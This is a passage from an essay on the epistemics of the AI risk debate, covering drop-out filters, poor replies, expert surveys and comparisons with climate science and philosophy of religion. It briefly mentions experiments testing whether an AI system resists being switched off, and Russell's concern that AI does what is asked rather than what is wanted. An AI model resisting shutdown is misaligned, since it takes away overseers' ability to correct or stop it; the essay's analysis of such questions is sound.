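### Principled reasons for not engaging

All of these people might answer if they had more time, freedom or evidence. Others think it can be rational to ignore an argument, or to listen to it and remain unconvinced, even when you can't say what is wrong with it.

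Scott Alexander calls one such attitude "epistemic learned helplessness". When he read Immanuel Velikovsky's fringe theories of ancient history, he found them convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He concluded that in this subject, whether he found an argument convincing had little to do with whether it was true, and that he should stick with the mainstream historians. This seems right, because if a skilled writer could convince you of a false theory 80 percent as often as a true one, being convinced gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.25.

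But the attitude suits people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in the relevant field. Alexander was glad that some people don't share it, because somebody has to notice when the accepted view is wrong. For AI, many of the people who notice will have to be AI researchers. Someone with this attitude would reject a sound argument as readily as an unsound one, so her rejection of the case for AI risk doesn't support Skeptics, and an Advocate can't learn anything from her failure to answer it.

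The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a more general argument in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compares adopting the view of most experts, giving up on the question, and weighing the evidence yourself. If you could use an instrument that is right 80 percent of the time or one that is right 60 percent of the time, you would use the better one, and Huemer thinks the same applies when the worse one is your own judgment. He concludes that you should believe the experts if they agree. If they can't agree even with all their advantages, you should suspend judgment, because you probably won't do better.

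Experts disagree about AI risk, so Huemer would advise an ordinary reader to suspend judgment. That advice justifies not reading Bostrom, but it doesn't support someone who is confident that Bostrom is wrong without having read him.

Huemer's argument is also much less useful to the experts themselves. He notes that experts can't judge his thesis by consulting expert opinion until enough of them have examined it on its merits. The same is true of AI researchers judging the case for AI risk. If they all defer to one another, they will have a consensus without any of them having checked the case.

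Huemer allows that you may do better by thinking for yourself if the question isn't too hard and many of the experts haven't made a serious effort to assess the arguments. This exception closely fits the Advocates' complaint, but to use it, an Advocate would need evidence that both conditions hold. Showing that some experts might be biased or careless isn't enough, because ordinary readers might be worse.

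Vaidya (2013) replies to Huemer that rational assent always requires at least a minimal form of critical thinking. With AI risk, for example, you have to decide whether the relevant experts are AI researchers, forecasters or AI safety specialists before you can adopt the majority view, and you can't settle that by asking the experts.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that you can sometimes know that an argument's conclusion is false, and so be right to dismiss the argument, even though every step seems compelling and you can't find the flaw. One example is Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, which resemble the proof that one equals five. Fantl thinks this also holds for some controversial questions, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone.

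According to Fantl, this is often easier for amateurs than for experts. An amateur should expect to miss the flaw in a technical argument. Suppose she would miss the flaw in a bad argument 95 percent of the time and an expert would miss it 20 percent of the time. If neither can find a flaw, the likelihood ratio in favor of the argument is about 1.05 for the amateur and 5 for the expert.

So Fantl's defense gives the least protection to AI experts, the people Advocates most want to hear from. It also requires that you already know the conclusion is false, and that is much harder to know when the argument is about machines smarter than people than when it is about motion or arithmetic. A Skeptic could try to show that she knows this about AI, but she would need to give reasons, which an Advocate could then examine.

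### Poor replies

A critic who publishes a bad reply has at least noticed the argument and thought it worth answering. That rules out many of the innocent explanations for silence, so a poor reply can be stronger evidence than none, depending on how hard the critic tried. A bad paragraph in an interview is only slightly more informative than silence, but a bad book by someone who spent three years looking for the flaw would be evidence worth taking seriously.

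Raemon, the LessWrong user who thought that many critics had engaged badly, says poor replies played a large part in changing his own mind. For some time he didn't fully accept the arguments for AI risk, because they were complicated and he could imagine clever people making a convincing case even if the conclusion were false. He changed his mind over four years, partly because he read the replies, including some by people like the economist Robin Hanson, and found that the critics "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points."

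Noosphere89 answered that bad replies are only very limited evidence for the arguments. Unconvinced people tend to leave the discussion at various points (the drop-out filter), and Noosphere89 thinks this effect is usually strong and very hard to remove. A reader therefore can't easily tell whether the replies are bad because the arguments are good or because the people with better objections have left.

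Some made-up numbers show how both of them could be right. Suppose a typical reply would miss the main points 90 percent of the time if the case for AI risk is sound, and 70 percent of the time if it isn't, because many critics write quickly. One bad reply then gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Five independent ones give about 3.5, which would raise someone's probability that the case is sound from 10 percent to 28 percent. A patient reader could build up that real change over four years. But if all five critics were responding to the same misleading newspaper article, their replies are little more evidence than one.

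Raemon may also have been correcting an earlier judgment. Suppose the arguments alone would have brought him to 30 percent, but he stayed at 10 percent because so many clever people dismissed them. If he then learned that their dismissals rested on misunderstandings, he should move up to 30 percent. This is a good reason to raise his estimate, but not above the level the arguments alone would have supported.

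Bad replies are hard to use as a guard against clever arguments. To decide that a critic missed the main points, you need to know what the main points are, and you probably learned that from the people whose arguments you were worried about. Levy makes a similar objection to another of Joshi's arguments, that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts are seen to answer even bad objections. Levy replies that a layperson who can't judge the objections can't judge the answers either. Raemon knew the subject much better than most laypeople do, but someone who has read only one side should be careful about judging the other.

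False claims attract bad replies too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls that as a teenager he believed Graham Hancock's theory of a lost civilization like Atlantis. When he looked for rebuttals, skeptics called believers stupid or racist, said there was no evidence at all, or asked whether he thought he knew better than every historian. None of them explained Hancock's underwater pyramids, some of which he had seen for himself while scuba diving. He took about five years to work out that natural processes can produce very artificial-looking rocks and that the books about Atlantis contradicted one another.

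The teenage Alexander had good grounds, by Raemon's method, for becoming more confident about Atlantis, because he had checked the other side and it hadn't dealt with the main point. But most of the critics were right, and were so sure of the answer that they didn't bother to argue for it properly. Alexander now advises people who are tempted by a strange theory to ask whether it could be false even if most of the standard arguments against it are bad.

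### Whether published replies are a fair sample

The critics who publish may not have the best objections. People who are very confident, enjoy arguing or have a newspaper column will write more than people who are careful and busy. Advocates may then share the silliest replies because they are funny or easy to answer.

Suppose 100 capable people reject the case for AI risk, and 20 of them have a strong objection. If 10 percent of those 20 and 40 percent of the other 80 publish, there will be 2 strong replies and 32 weak ones. Someone who reads five of them at random has about a 72 percent chance of seeing no strong reply. She might conclude that skeptics have no strong objections, even though a fifth of them do.

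Failing to find a good objection can be some evidence that none exists. Good objections tend to spread, because other critics repeat them and editors prefer them. Anyone who could show that AI was safe would also have an eager audience today, including companies with a lot of money at stake. So a reader who has looked hard for the best replies, and asked Skeptics which ones they recommend, can learn much more than one who has read whatever came her way. But she should judge the case by the best reply she found, because if one objection is sound, it doesn't matter that the other 33 are terrible.

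Paul Crowley, a programmer, ran into the same problem when he surveyed writing against cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In the survey, published in 2010, he looked for technically informed criticism and found very little. That doesn't necessarily mean there isn't a good case against cryonics.

McGrew's questions suggest more caution. Specialists in freezing living tissue certainly knew about cryonics, but they had little reason to write a careful refutation because most of their colleagues already considered it disreputable. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a rule allowing it to expel members who froze dead people in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics also relies on medicine that doesn't exist yet, which makes it hard for anyone to refute. Crowley would therefore probably have found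 much the same writing whether or not cryonics can work. His survey is weak evidence that the public critics of cryonics were wrong, though it is decent evidence that they hadn't studied it carefully.

Far more people have skills that bear on AI risk, and the subject is now much more respectable than cryonics was in 2010, so a lack of good replies would be stronger evidence. Critics have published many replies of varying quality. But anyone who wants to know whether a good objection exists would do better to ask for one than to wait. Karnofsky did this when he commissioned outside experts to review his reports on AI timelines, which gave them both the time and a reason to look for flaws. Suppose a paid, hostile reviewer would find a real flaw, if there is one, 70 percent of the time. If she reports none, the likelihood ratio is about 3, using the earlier 90 percent figure for a sound case.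 If twenty bystanders each had a 2 percent chance of publishing a good rebuttal and none did, the ratio is about 1.35.

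## How people dropping out can make the well-informed agree

People tend to stop reading an argument when it doesn't convince them, unless they have to finish it, as a paid reviewer does. Those who finish will then mostly be people who liked what they read, and they may agree with one another even if the argument is bad. This is a problem for premise 2 of the engagement test, that experts who engage mostly come to agree.

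The economist Philip Trammell described the problem in a short blog essay, which Noosphere89 quotes in a LessWrong post of the same name. Trammell's two examples of unusual claims are that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.

### Trammell's argument

Someone hears an unusual claim and listens to a believer's first round of arguments for it. How compelling she finds them depends on their actual strength plus a random error that averages out to zero across people. For example, she might be tired, or might know a vivid example that makes a weak argument look good. If she doesn't find the arguments compelling enough, she drops out. Otherwise, she tells the believer what still bothers her, hears a second round of arguments in reply, and decides again whether to go on.

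After a few rounds, most of the people who have studied the arguments in depth may be believers, because only people persuaded by the earlier arguments, partly by luck, went on to hear the deeper ones. Trammell says that if you picked people at random and made them hear every argument, most would not be persuaded.

Trammell finds another version more disturbing. Suppose the argument is a long, fuzzy chain of steps, each of which sounds plausible. Ann thinks nobody will build machines smarter than people this century. Ben thinks somebody will, but doubts that such machines would resist being switched off. Carla accepts both points but thinks engineers would notice the problem and fix it in time. Ben and Carla both think Ann is wrong, and Ben's and Carla's objections may likewise each be rejected by the other two. An Advocate can then truthfully tell each of them that most people who have considered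 their objection reject it, even though all three reject the conclusion.

Believers end up feeling very secure, because they know that most people who engage agree with them and that nearly everyone who knows the answer to a skeptic's objection thinks the objection is false. Trammell's argument shows that this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The believers could still be right, since the same thing can happen when the claim is true.

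Noosphere89 adds a complication that isn't in Trammell's essay. In some fields a few people are far more able than everyone else. A small group with an extreme view might be right, and small because hardly anyone else can follow the argument, or the drop-out filter might have produced the group. It's very hard to tell which from outside. The worry is reasonable but probably applies less to AI than to some other subjects. In the interview passage that Noosphere89 quotes in support, the speaker says that ability matters most in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, and that machine learning depends much more on experiment and engineering.

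### Five steps and a thousand people

Suppose the case for some claim has five steps, 80 percent of the people who hear each step accept it, and everyone who rejects a step leaves. Of 1,000 people who start, 800 hear the second step, 640 the third, 512 the fourth and 410 the last. Of those 410, 328 accept it. So 80 percent of the people who heard all five steps believe the claim, compared with 33 percent of the people who started.

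The 672 skeptics share no single objection. The largest group, the 200 who left at the first step, was outnumbered four to one by the people who accepted that step. If all 1,000 had heard the whole argument and voted on each step separately, at the same rates, every step would have passed 800 to 200, even though two-thirds of the voters would have rejected the conclusion. Philosophers who study group decisions call this the discursive dilemma.

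If the case were stronger and 95 percent of people accepted each of five steps, then out of 1,000 people, 815 would hear the last step and 774 would accept it. So 95 percent of the fully informed would believe the conclusion, as would 77 percent of everyone who started. With five steps, Trammell's statement that most people would not be persuaded is true only if fewer than about 87 percent accept each step.

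| How many accept each step | Hear the last step | Accept it | Believers among the fully informed | Believers among all who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 410 | 328 | 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 815 | 774 | 95% | 77% |
| 10% the first, 95% each later one | 86 | 81 | 95% | 8% |

Now suppose that a sound case persuades 95 percent of hearers at each step and an unsound one persuades 80 percent. You meet a fully informed person who believes the case. Her belief is about 1.2 times as likely if the case is sound (0.95 divided by 0.8), so if you started out giving the case a 10 percent chance of being sound, you should now give it about 12 percent. If you instead pick someone at random from everyone who started, the chance that she accepts every step is 0.77 for a sound case and 0.33 for an unsound one. Finding that she believes is then about 2.4 times as likely if the case is sound, which raises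 your estimate from 10 percent to 21 percent.

A fully informed person who does not believe is much stronger evidence than one who does. A fully informed person would be a skeptic 20 percent of the time if the case is unsound and 5 percent of the time if it is sound, a ratio of 4 to 1 against the case. It takes about eight informed believers to cancel out one informed skeptic. People usually give the skeptic less weight instead, treating the occasional well-read dissenter as an eccentric whom the majority has outvoted.

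A large survey of well-informed people would not solve the problem in practice, because nobody knows how convincing each step is. With the made-up numbers here it would, since 95 percent is easy to tell from 80 percent. But the share of believers among the fully informed depends only on the last step, because everyone who rejected an earlier one has dropped out. In the bottom row of the table, nine in ten people drop out at the first step, and those who remain to the end agree exactly as much as they do in the strong case above it.

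So you would want to know how many people started studying the arguments, how many stopped, and why. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients who feel no better stop taking a drug. They usually report results for everyone assigned the drug, including those who quit. Hardly anyone keeps such records for arguments about AI risk.

### What if people leave for other reasons?

Real people don't go through arguments one at a time and leave at the first bad one. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Noosphere89's post, suggests a model in which people look at all the arguments, at different rates, and get fed up with the whole subject. Steiner thinks this makes little difference, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose 328 of 1,000 people are inclined to believe the claim after a quick look, and the other 672 aren't. If 60 percent of the believers and 15 percent of the doubters eventually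 work through a long reading list, believers will make up about 66 percent of the well-read, double their original share.

A skeptic in Trammell's version can say which step she rejected, but in Steiner's she may only have a general feeling that the case is weak, and she will look like someone who hasn't read enough.

Trammell's random errors may also not be independent, since some people may be receptive to a whole style of argument and others may dislike all of it. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 accept each step 95 percent of the time and the other 700 accept each step 40 percent of the time. Then 57 percent accept the first step. Of those who reach each later step, 68 percent accept the second, 79 percent the third, 87 percent the fourth and 91 percent the fifth. The acceptance rate rises because people who dislike this kind of argument drop out, though someone watching would naturally conclude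 that the later steps are better. Only 24 percent of those who started accept the conclusion.

Whether this counts against the claim depends on why the 300 are receptive. Their agreement is worth a lot if they are better at the subject, but very little if they grew up on science fiction or enjoy feeling that they have seen something others missed. The acceptance rates would look the same in both cases.

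Many people stop reading for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as a new baby or a deadline. Random departures don't bias the group that remains. If half the audience left at random and the rest stayed to the end whatever they thought, 33 percent of those who finished would believe, the same as if everyone had stayed. But departures are probably rarely quite random. Someone who thinks AI may kill her children is more likely to find time to read about it than someone who thinks the idea is silly.

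Other people stay because they disagree. Suppose 100 of the 590 people who would have left before the last step instead read everything so they can write a rebuttal. The share of believers among the fully informed then falls from 80 percent to 64 percent. The drop-out filter therefore has less effect in a field with many determined critics, and agreement there is stronger evidence.

If one of these critics changes his mind, that is unusually good evidence for the case, because he didn't keep reading out of sympathy with it. Suppose a hostile reader would be persuaded 20 percent of the time if the case is sound and 2 percent of the time if it isn't. Persuading him then gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the case. Failing to persuade him gives a ratio of only about 1.2 against it, since people who set out to refute something usually think they have succeeded.

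The model also leaves out people who keep reading and never make up their minds. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a first-person account by a data scientist who had a background in machine learning and helped organize an effective altruism group in Finland. She struggled to understand why others in the movement were so worried, and wrote the essay to work out what was stopping her from thinking clearly about the subject. She didn't drop out, but she remained unpersuaded. If 60 of the 82 fully informed people who reject the last step were instead undecided like her, and a survey recorded only people with a definite view, the recorded share of believers would rise from 80 percent to 94 percent.

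### Missing critics and missing arguments

1a3orn draws a prediction from the filter: a movement whose case has a worse step somewhere should face fewer objections to the steps after it. In the original example, 200 people leave at the first step and 472 reject one of the later ones. These 472 are the people best placed to criticize the later steps, because they have heard them and disagree. If the first step were so off-putting that only 20 percent of people got past it, instead of 80 percent, the number of later critics would fall to 118.

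If each of them has a 1 percent chance of publishing a really good objection, the chance that at least one appears falls from 99 percent to about 69 percent. The remaining believers still make up 80 percent of the fully informed. They have made their case worse and lost three-quarters of their followers, but the rest of the argument now looks harder to refute. 1a3orn thinks belief systems that work this way tend to survive.

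An Advocate who wants useful criticism therefore has a practical reason to drop the insults and the least believable claims from the opening chapter. A Skeptic who says nobody has answered her objections to the AI safety movement should ask whether she has also put people off.

In a 2023 essay explaining his skepticism about AI risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere points to a selection effect in which arguments get found. People who believe in a danger have more reason to look for arguments that it is real, and may be paid to, while people who don't believe in it mostly work on something else. Suppose there are 20 good points to find on each side. If believers working full time find 15 of theirs and doubters working in their spare time find 3, even a fair reader who studies all 18 will probably side with the believers.

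This problem matters because Trammell's solution doesn't fix it. If you picked people at random and made them hear every existing argument, you would remove the drop-out filter, but they would still hear a one-sided collection. You would also have to pay someone to look for the missing arguments.

Yudkowsky helped found MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. He expected the results to be good but changed his mind within a few years. So at least one of the people who produced the early arguments for AI risk started out wanting the opposite conclusion. This is some evidence that those arguments weren't simply what a worried person would come up with. It is weaker evidence about later arguments, made when people were joining the field because they were already worried.

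### Random listeners and volunteers

There has been one rough attempt to test Trammell's claim about randomly chosen people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public. In the main poll, 500 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one short argument, and estimated the chance again. Twenty percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them.

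The polls suggest that the random error in Trammell's model is large. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, although it did poorly at raising their estimates. In an early round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, and no participant saw more than one argument, so the results can't show how many people a full case would persuade. But if most people barely react to the first argument they see, anyone who goes on to read three books about AI risk is already unusual.

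Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a very different audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on their book, then answered questions from Kestin and the audience, including counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate was already about 50 percent before the event. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about companies, and the median answer was 5 percent.

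Much of the filtering had therefore happened before anyone spoke, because people who think the idea is ridiculous don't usually go to a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

By the end of the talk, the median estimate was about 70 percent. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, and these ten had presumably heard most of the material before. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave no higher estimates than people who had heard little. If studying the arguments steadily persuaded people, you might expect the well-read to have arrived more worried. One possible explanation for why they didn't is that newcomers who weren't worried stayed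 at home.

The study also had drop-outs. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 can't be matched to an answer in the second. Of the 89 Kestin and Soares could match, 29 raised their estimates, or 33 percent. If none of the missing 40 did, the figure for everyone who started would be 22 percent. Perhaps most of the 40 left for reasons unrelated to the talk, but an organizer who wants to know how persuasive a talk is should try to find out why they left.

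The audience does not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because an hour with a practiced speaker should change people's views more than a paragraph on a screen. A better test would offer the same course to randomly chosen people, pay them to finish it, and ask all of them what they thought at the end.

### Two fields where specialists agree

Some groups of experts agree because the evidence convinced them, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every consensus as the result of people dropping out. Climate science and philosophy of religion are useful to compare because specialists in each field agree with one another much more than they agree with others in their wider discipline.

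In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of more than 3,000 earth scientists. Eighty-two percent said that human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures, including 75 of the 77 climate specialists who published mostly on climate change. Anderegg and colleagues, in *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), ranked 1,372 climate researchers by how much they had published. Of those who had published the most, 97 to 98 percent supported the main conclusions of the UN's climate panel, and the researchers who doubted those conclusions had generally published far less. When Krista Myers and colleagues repeated the earth scientists' survey for a 2021 paper, 91 percent agreed that people were causing the warming, and agreement was again highest among the most active specialists.

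Philosophers' views on God show a similar pattern. *What do philosophers believe?* reports Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 14.6 percent accepted or leaned toward theism. The strongest link they found between philosophers' views and their specialties was between theism and philosophy of religion. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) reports that 72.3 percent of the 47 specialists in that survey were theists. The gap remained in 2020, when 18.9 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward theism, according to *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), compared with 69.5 percent of specialists, according to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*

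A theist could apply the engagement test to these numbers. She might say that most philosophers are atheists, but most of them haven't studied the arguments for God, and those who have mostly believe. Advocates make a similar argument about AI researchers. Few atheists will find the theist's argument persuasive. Most will point out that people who already believe in God are more likely to want to study those arguments.

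De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and analyzed 139 replies. Forty-four percent mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, while 33 percent mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7 percent said that they wanted to defend or spread their views. Most were religious people who wanted to think carefully about their religion. That is a good reason to study philosophy, but it means that they were already believers when they entered the field.

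De Cruz's counts allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Of the 118 respondents who now call themselves theists, atheists or agnostics, 85 are theists. Eleven of those 85 used to be atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics used to be religious. That means about 86 of the 118 started out as believers, so the share of theists was about 73 percent at the start and is about 72 percent now. People did change their minds, including one man who began to lose his faith while reading David Hume at university, but the changes almost cancel out, so the theist majority seems to have been there from the beginning.

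About a third of those who started without religious belief gained it, and only about a seventh of the believers lost it. A theist might cite these rates in her favor, but they could be misleading because the survey reached only people who were in the field at the time. Someone who loses his faith may lose interest in the subject and leave, and someone who finds God at 20 may choose the field for that reason.

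In 2010 the philosopher Keith Parsons, an atheist, announced that he was giving up philosophy of religion because he no longer thought the case for theism was worth taking seriously. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, mentions the stir this prominent "defection" caused. When someone like Parsons leaves, the remaining specialists agree with one another slightly more, even though nobody has offered a new argument. Kraay reports a larger survey in which 70 of 101 specialists leaned toward theism and 20 toward atheism. If 10 of the atheists had followed Parsons, the theists' share would have risen from 69 percent to 77 percent.

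Selective dropout may affect the wider profession too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, whose author is a theist, argues that many students find philosophy courses hostile to religion, so believers are more likely to give up the subject after a course or two. If so, philosophers in general aren't a neutral sample of people who started thinking about God either, and their atheism is weaker evidence than atheists tend to assume. This seems fair, but it only gives another reason not to trust a headcount, so it can't restore the specialists' agreement as evidence for God.

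### What makes the climate consensus different

We can't tell these two fields apart from the headcounts. Some people who reject the climate consensus attribute it to a filter, saying that journals and universities keep doubters out. Anderegg and colleagues judged expertise partly by counting publications, so their figures alone couldn't refute this claim. There are reasons to trust climate scientists more, but they don't come from the headcounts.

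Climate scientists probably enter their field for more varied reasons. Someone can want to study clouds, oceans or ancient ice without having an opinion about global warming, and many of today's senior researchers began before it was a major political issue. A survey like De Cruz's could test this.

More importantly, climate scientists have data that don't depend on who is still in the debate. Thermometers, satellites, ocean floats and ice cores all give evidence of warming, and rival governments run many of the instruments. A doubter can therefore check the early steps of the argument without relying on believers. The physicist Richard Muller did this, like the hostile reader in the earlier example who reaches the end despite disliking the beginning. He distrusted the existing temperature records and assembled a team to reanalyze the data, partly funded by a foundation linked to Charles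 Koch, who was well known for funding groups that opposed climate policy. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause.

Philosophers of religion mostly have arguments rather than measurements. An atheist and a theist who disagree about whether the universe needs a creator cannot settle the question by collecting better data.

Climate scientists have also made predictions that came true. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Fourteen matched what happened, after they allowed for differences between the expected and actual greenhouse gases and other influences. People dropping out of the field could explain why those who remain agree that the planet will warm, but not why the projections were accurate.

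The last difference is who changes their mind, and in which direction. If a consensus came only from people leaving, nobody in the field would have changed their mind. Conversions are therefore a sign that something besides people leaving contributed to the consensus, provided you also count those who convert and then leave. Climate science has had converts both ways. Judith Curry, a climatologist who used to defend the consensus, became one of its best-known critics. But Muller's conversion to it followed new work on the data, and the consensus remained about as strong over a decade while the evidence kept growing. Philosophers of religion change their minds in both directions in nearly equal numbers, and philosophers in general rarely change them. When Bourget and Chalmers compared the same people's answers in 2009 and 2020, most of the shifts were under 2 percentage points.

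On most of these points, AI risk falls between the two fields. Many people join AI safety organizations because they are already worried, as philosophers of religion often enter their field because they already believe. But researchers can now measure some of the things the arguments are about. Anyone with access to a current AI system, including people who doubt the result, can run an experiment to see whether it resists being switched off. The later steps of the case, which concern much more capable machines, still rest mainly on argument.

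The record of predictions also bears on some steps of the argument more than others. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. That should make people who predicted fast progress more credible, and many of them were Advocates. But it is evidence for the step that says such machines are coming, so people who left the debate because they doubted that step now have a good reason to come back and hear the rest. Those who left because they think people will be able to control the machines have learned much less from it.

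## Whether AI researchers who know the arguments worry more

People who attend a talk about AI extinction have chosen to be there, so their opinions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Surveys emailed to researchers regardless of their views are a better test of the first two premises, that most dissenting experts haven't engaged with the arguments and that those who do engage mostly come to agree. If researchers who knew the arguments were no more worried than those who didn't, premise 2 would probably be false, and there would be no difference for the drop-out filter to explain.

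### Researchers who had thought about it a lot

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest test, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal. Those who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans gave a median 9 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Those who said "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5 percent. These answers are three years old, and many researchers may have changed their minds since.

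The question measures engagement only loosely. "A lot" meant having thought enough to have your own views, so a researcher could choose it without having read any of the arguments for AI risk. "Social impacts" also covers much more than extinction, so someone who had spent years thinking about unemployment could truthfully answer "a great deal".

The difference is also small. Even if thinking about the subject caused all of it, moving from 5 percent to 9 percent multiplies the odds by only about 1.9, while moving from 5 percent to 50 percent would multiply them by 19. Whether these researchers "come to agree" therefore depends on which Advocate they are supposed to agree with. Both medians are well above the 1 percent that Chappell thinks would justify urgent work, so by that standard most researchers agree before they have thought much about the subject. Both medians are also far from the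 view that extinction is almost inevitable.

The result may not be reliable. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Both groups gave a median of 5 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. But a different table in the paper shows that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. A group's median can't be 5 percent if 71 percent of its members answered above 10 percent, so one of the tables must be wrong. The 71 percent is probably the mistake, because the group sizes in that table would then imply that only about 27 of the other 970 respondents gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to believe.

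Long experience in AI doesn't seem to make researchers more worried. Among those who had worked in their current area for at least 20 years, 48 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all participants.

Earlier rounds of the survey provide another check. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, ChatGPT came out and two widely publicized open letters warned about AI, so many more researchers must have come across the arguments. Over that period, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, as in 2016, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 percent to 38 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were not all the same people and some may have become more hopeful for other reasons. But if hearing the arguments usually persuaded researchers, you would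 expect these numbers to have risen. Researchers did move toward Advocates on what to do, with the share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rising from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023.

The 2023 survey also gave some participants a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will do exactly what you ask for and not what you want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most of them did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A researcher can therefore accept an Advocate's argument without agreeing that much more should be done about it now.

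Many AI researchers apply something like the engagement test to people who worry about AI risk. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of the general public, but an Advocate who says that Skeptics haven't understood the arguments should expect Skeptics to reply that Advocates haven't understood AI research.

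### Newer surveys

Another round of the survey ran in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Other recent surveys have asked different questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one in which existential risk was not among researchers' top ten concerns, and only 3 percent said it worried them most. But someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. AI Impacts also puts that survey's response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for its own 2023 survey.

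A 2025 survey of forecasters gives the opposite impression. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 percent. Epoch AI describes these respondents as, roughly, junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers from that community and the wider existential risk field, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent.

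The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. These forecasts suggest that both groups take AI accidents and misuse seriously, but a disaster of that size is far short of extinction.

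Comparing one survey with another therefore won't show whether knowing the arguments makes people worry. That requires comparing people who know the arguments with people who don't, using the same questions.

### Who knows the vocabulary

Severin Field attempted this comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

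Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had "only heard of" it. The study's abstract says that just 21 percent had heard of the term, but the body of the paper gives 21 percent as the share who knew it well or fairly well. The remaining 16 percent or so must have known a little about it. At least 37 percent had therefore heard of it, as had some of the 63 percent, so the abstract greatly understates how many AI experts knew the term.

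Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none). Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05.

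A handful of people may have produced most of the correlation. All nine of the average ratings that Field reports for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Those seven strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.27. If the seven also knew the term well, as you would expect, they could account for two-thirds or more of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study, so they may not be typical even of safety researchers.

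Premise 1 is only about people who dissent. Forty-three percent of the sample agreed that the risks are overstated. Field doesn't report how many of them knew the term "instrumental convergence", but the correlation allows a rough estimate. If both answers are treated as yes or no, about 76 percent of these dissenters had at most heard of the term, compared with about 53 percent of everyone else. That supports premise 1 if knowing the term is a fair test of engagement. But by the same test, most non-dissenters hadn't engaged either.

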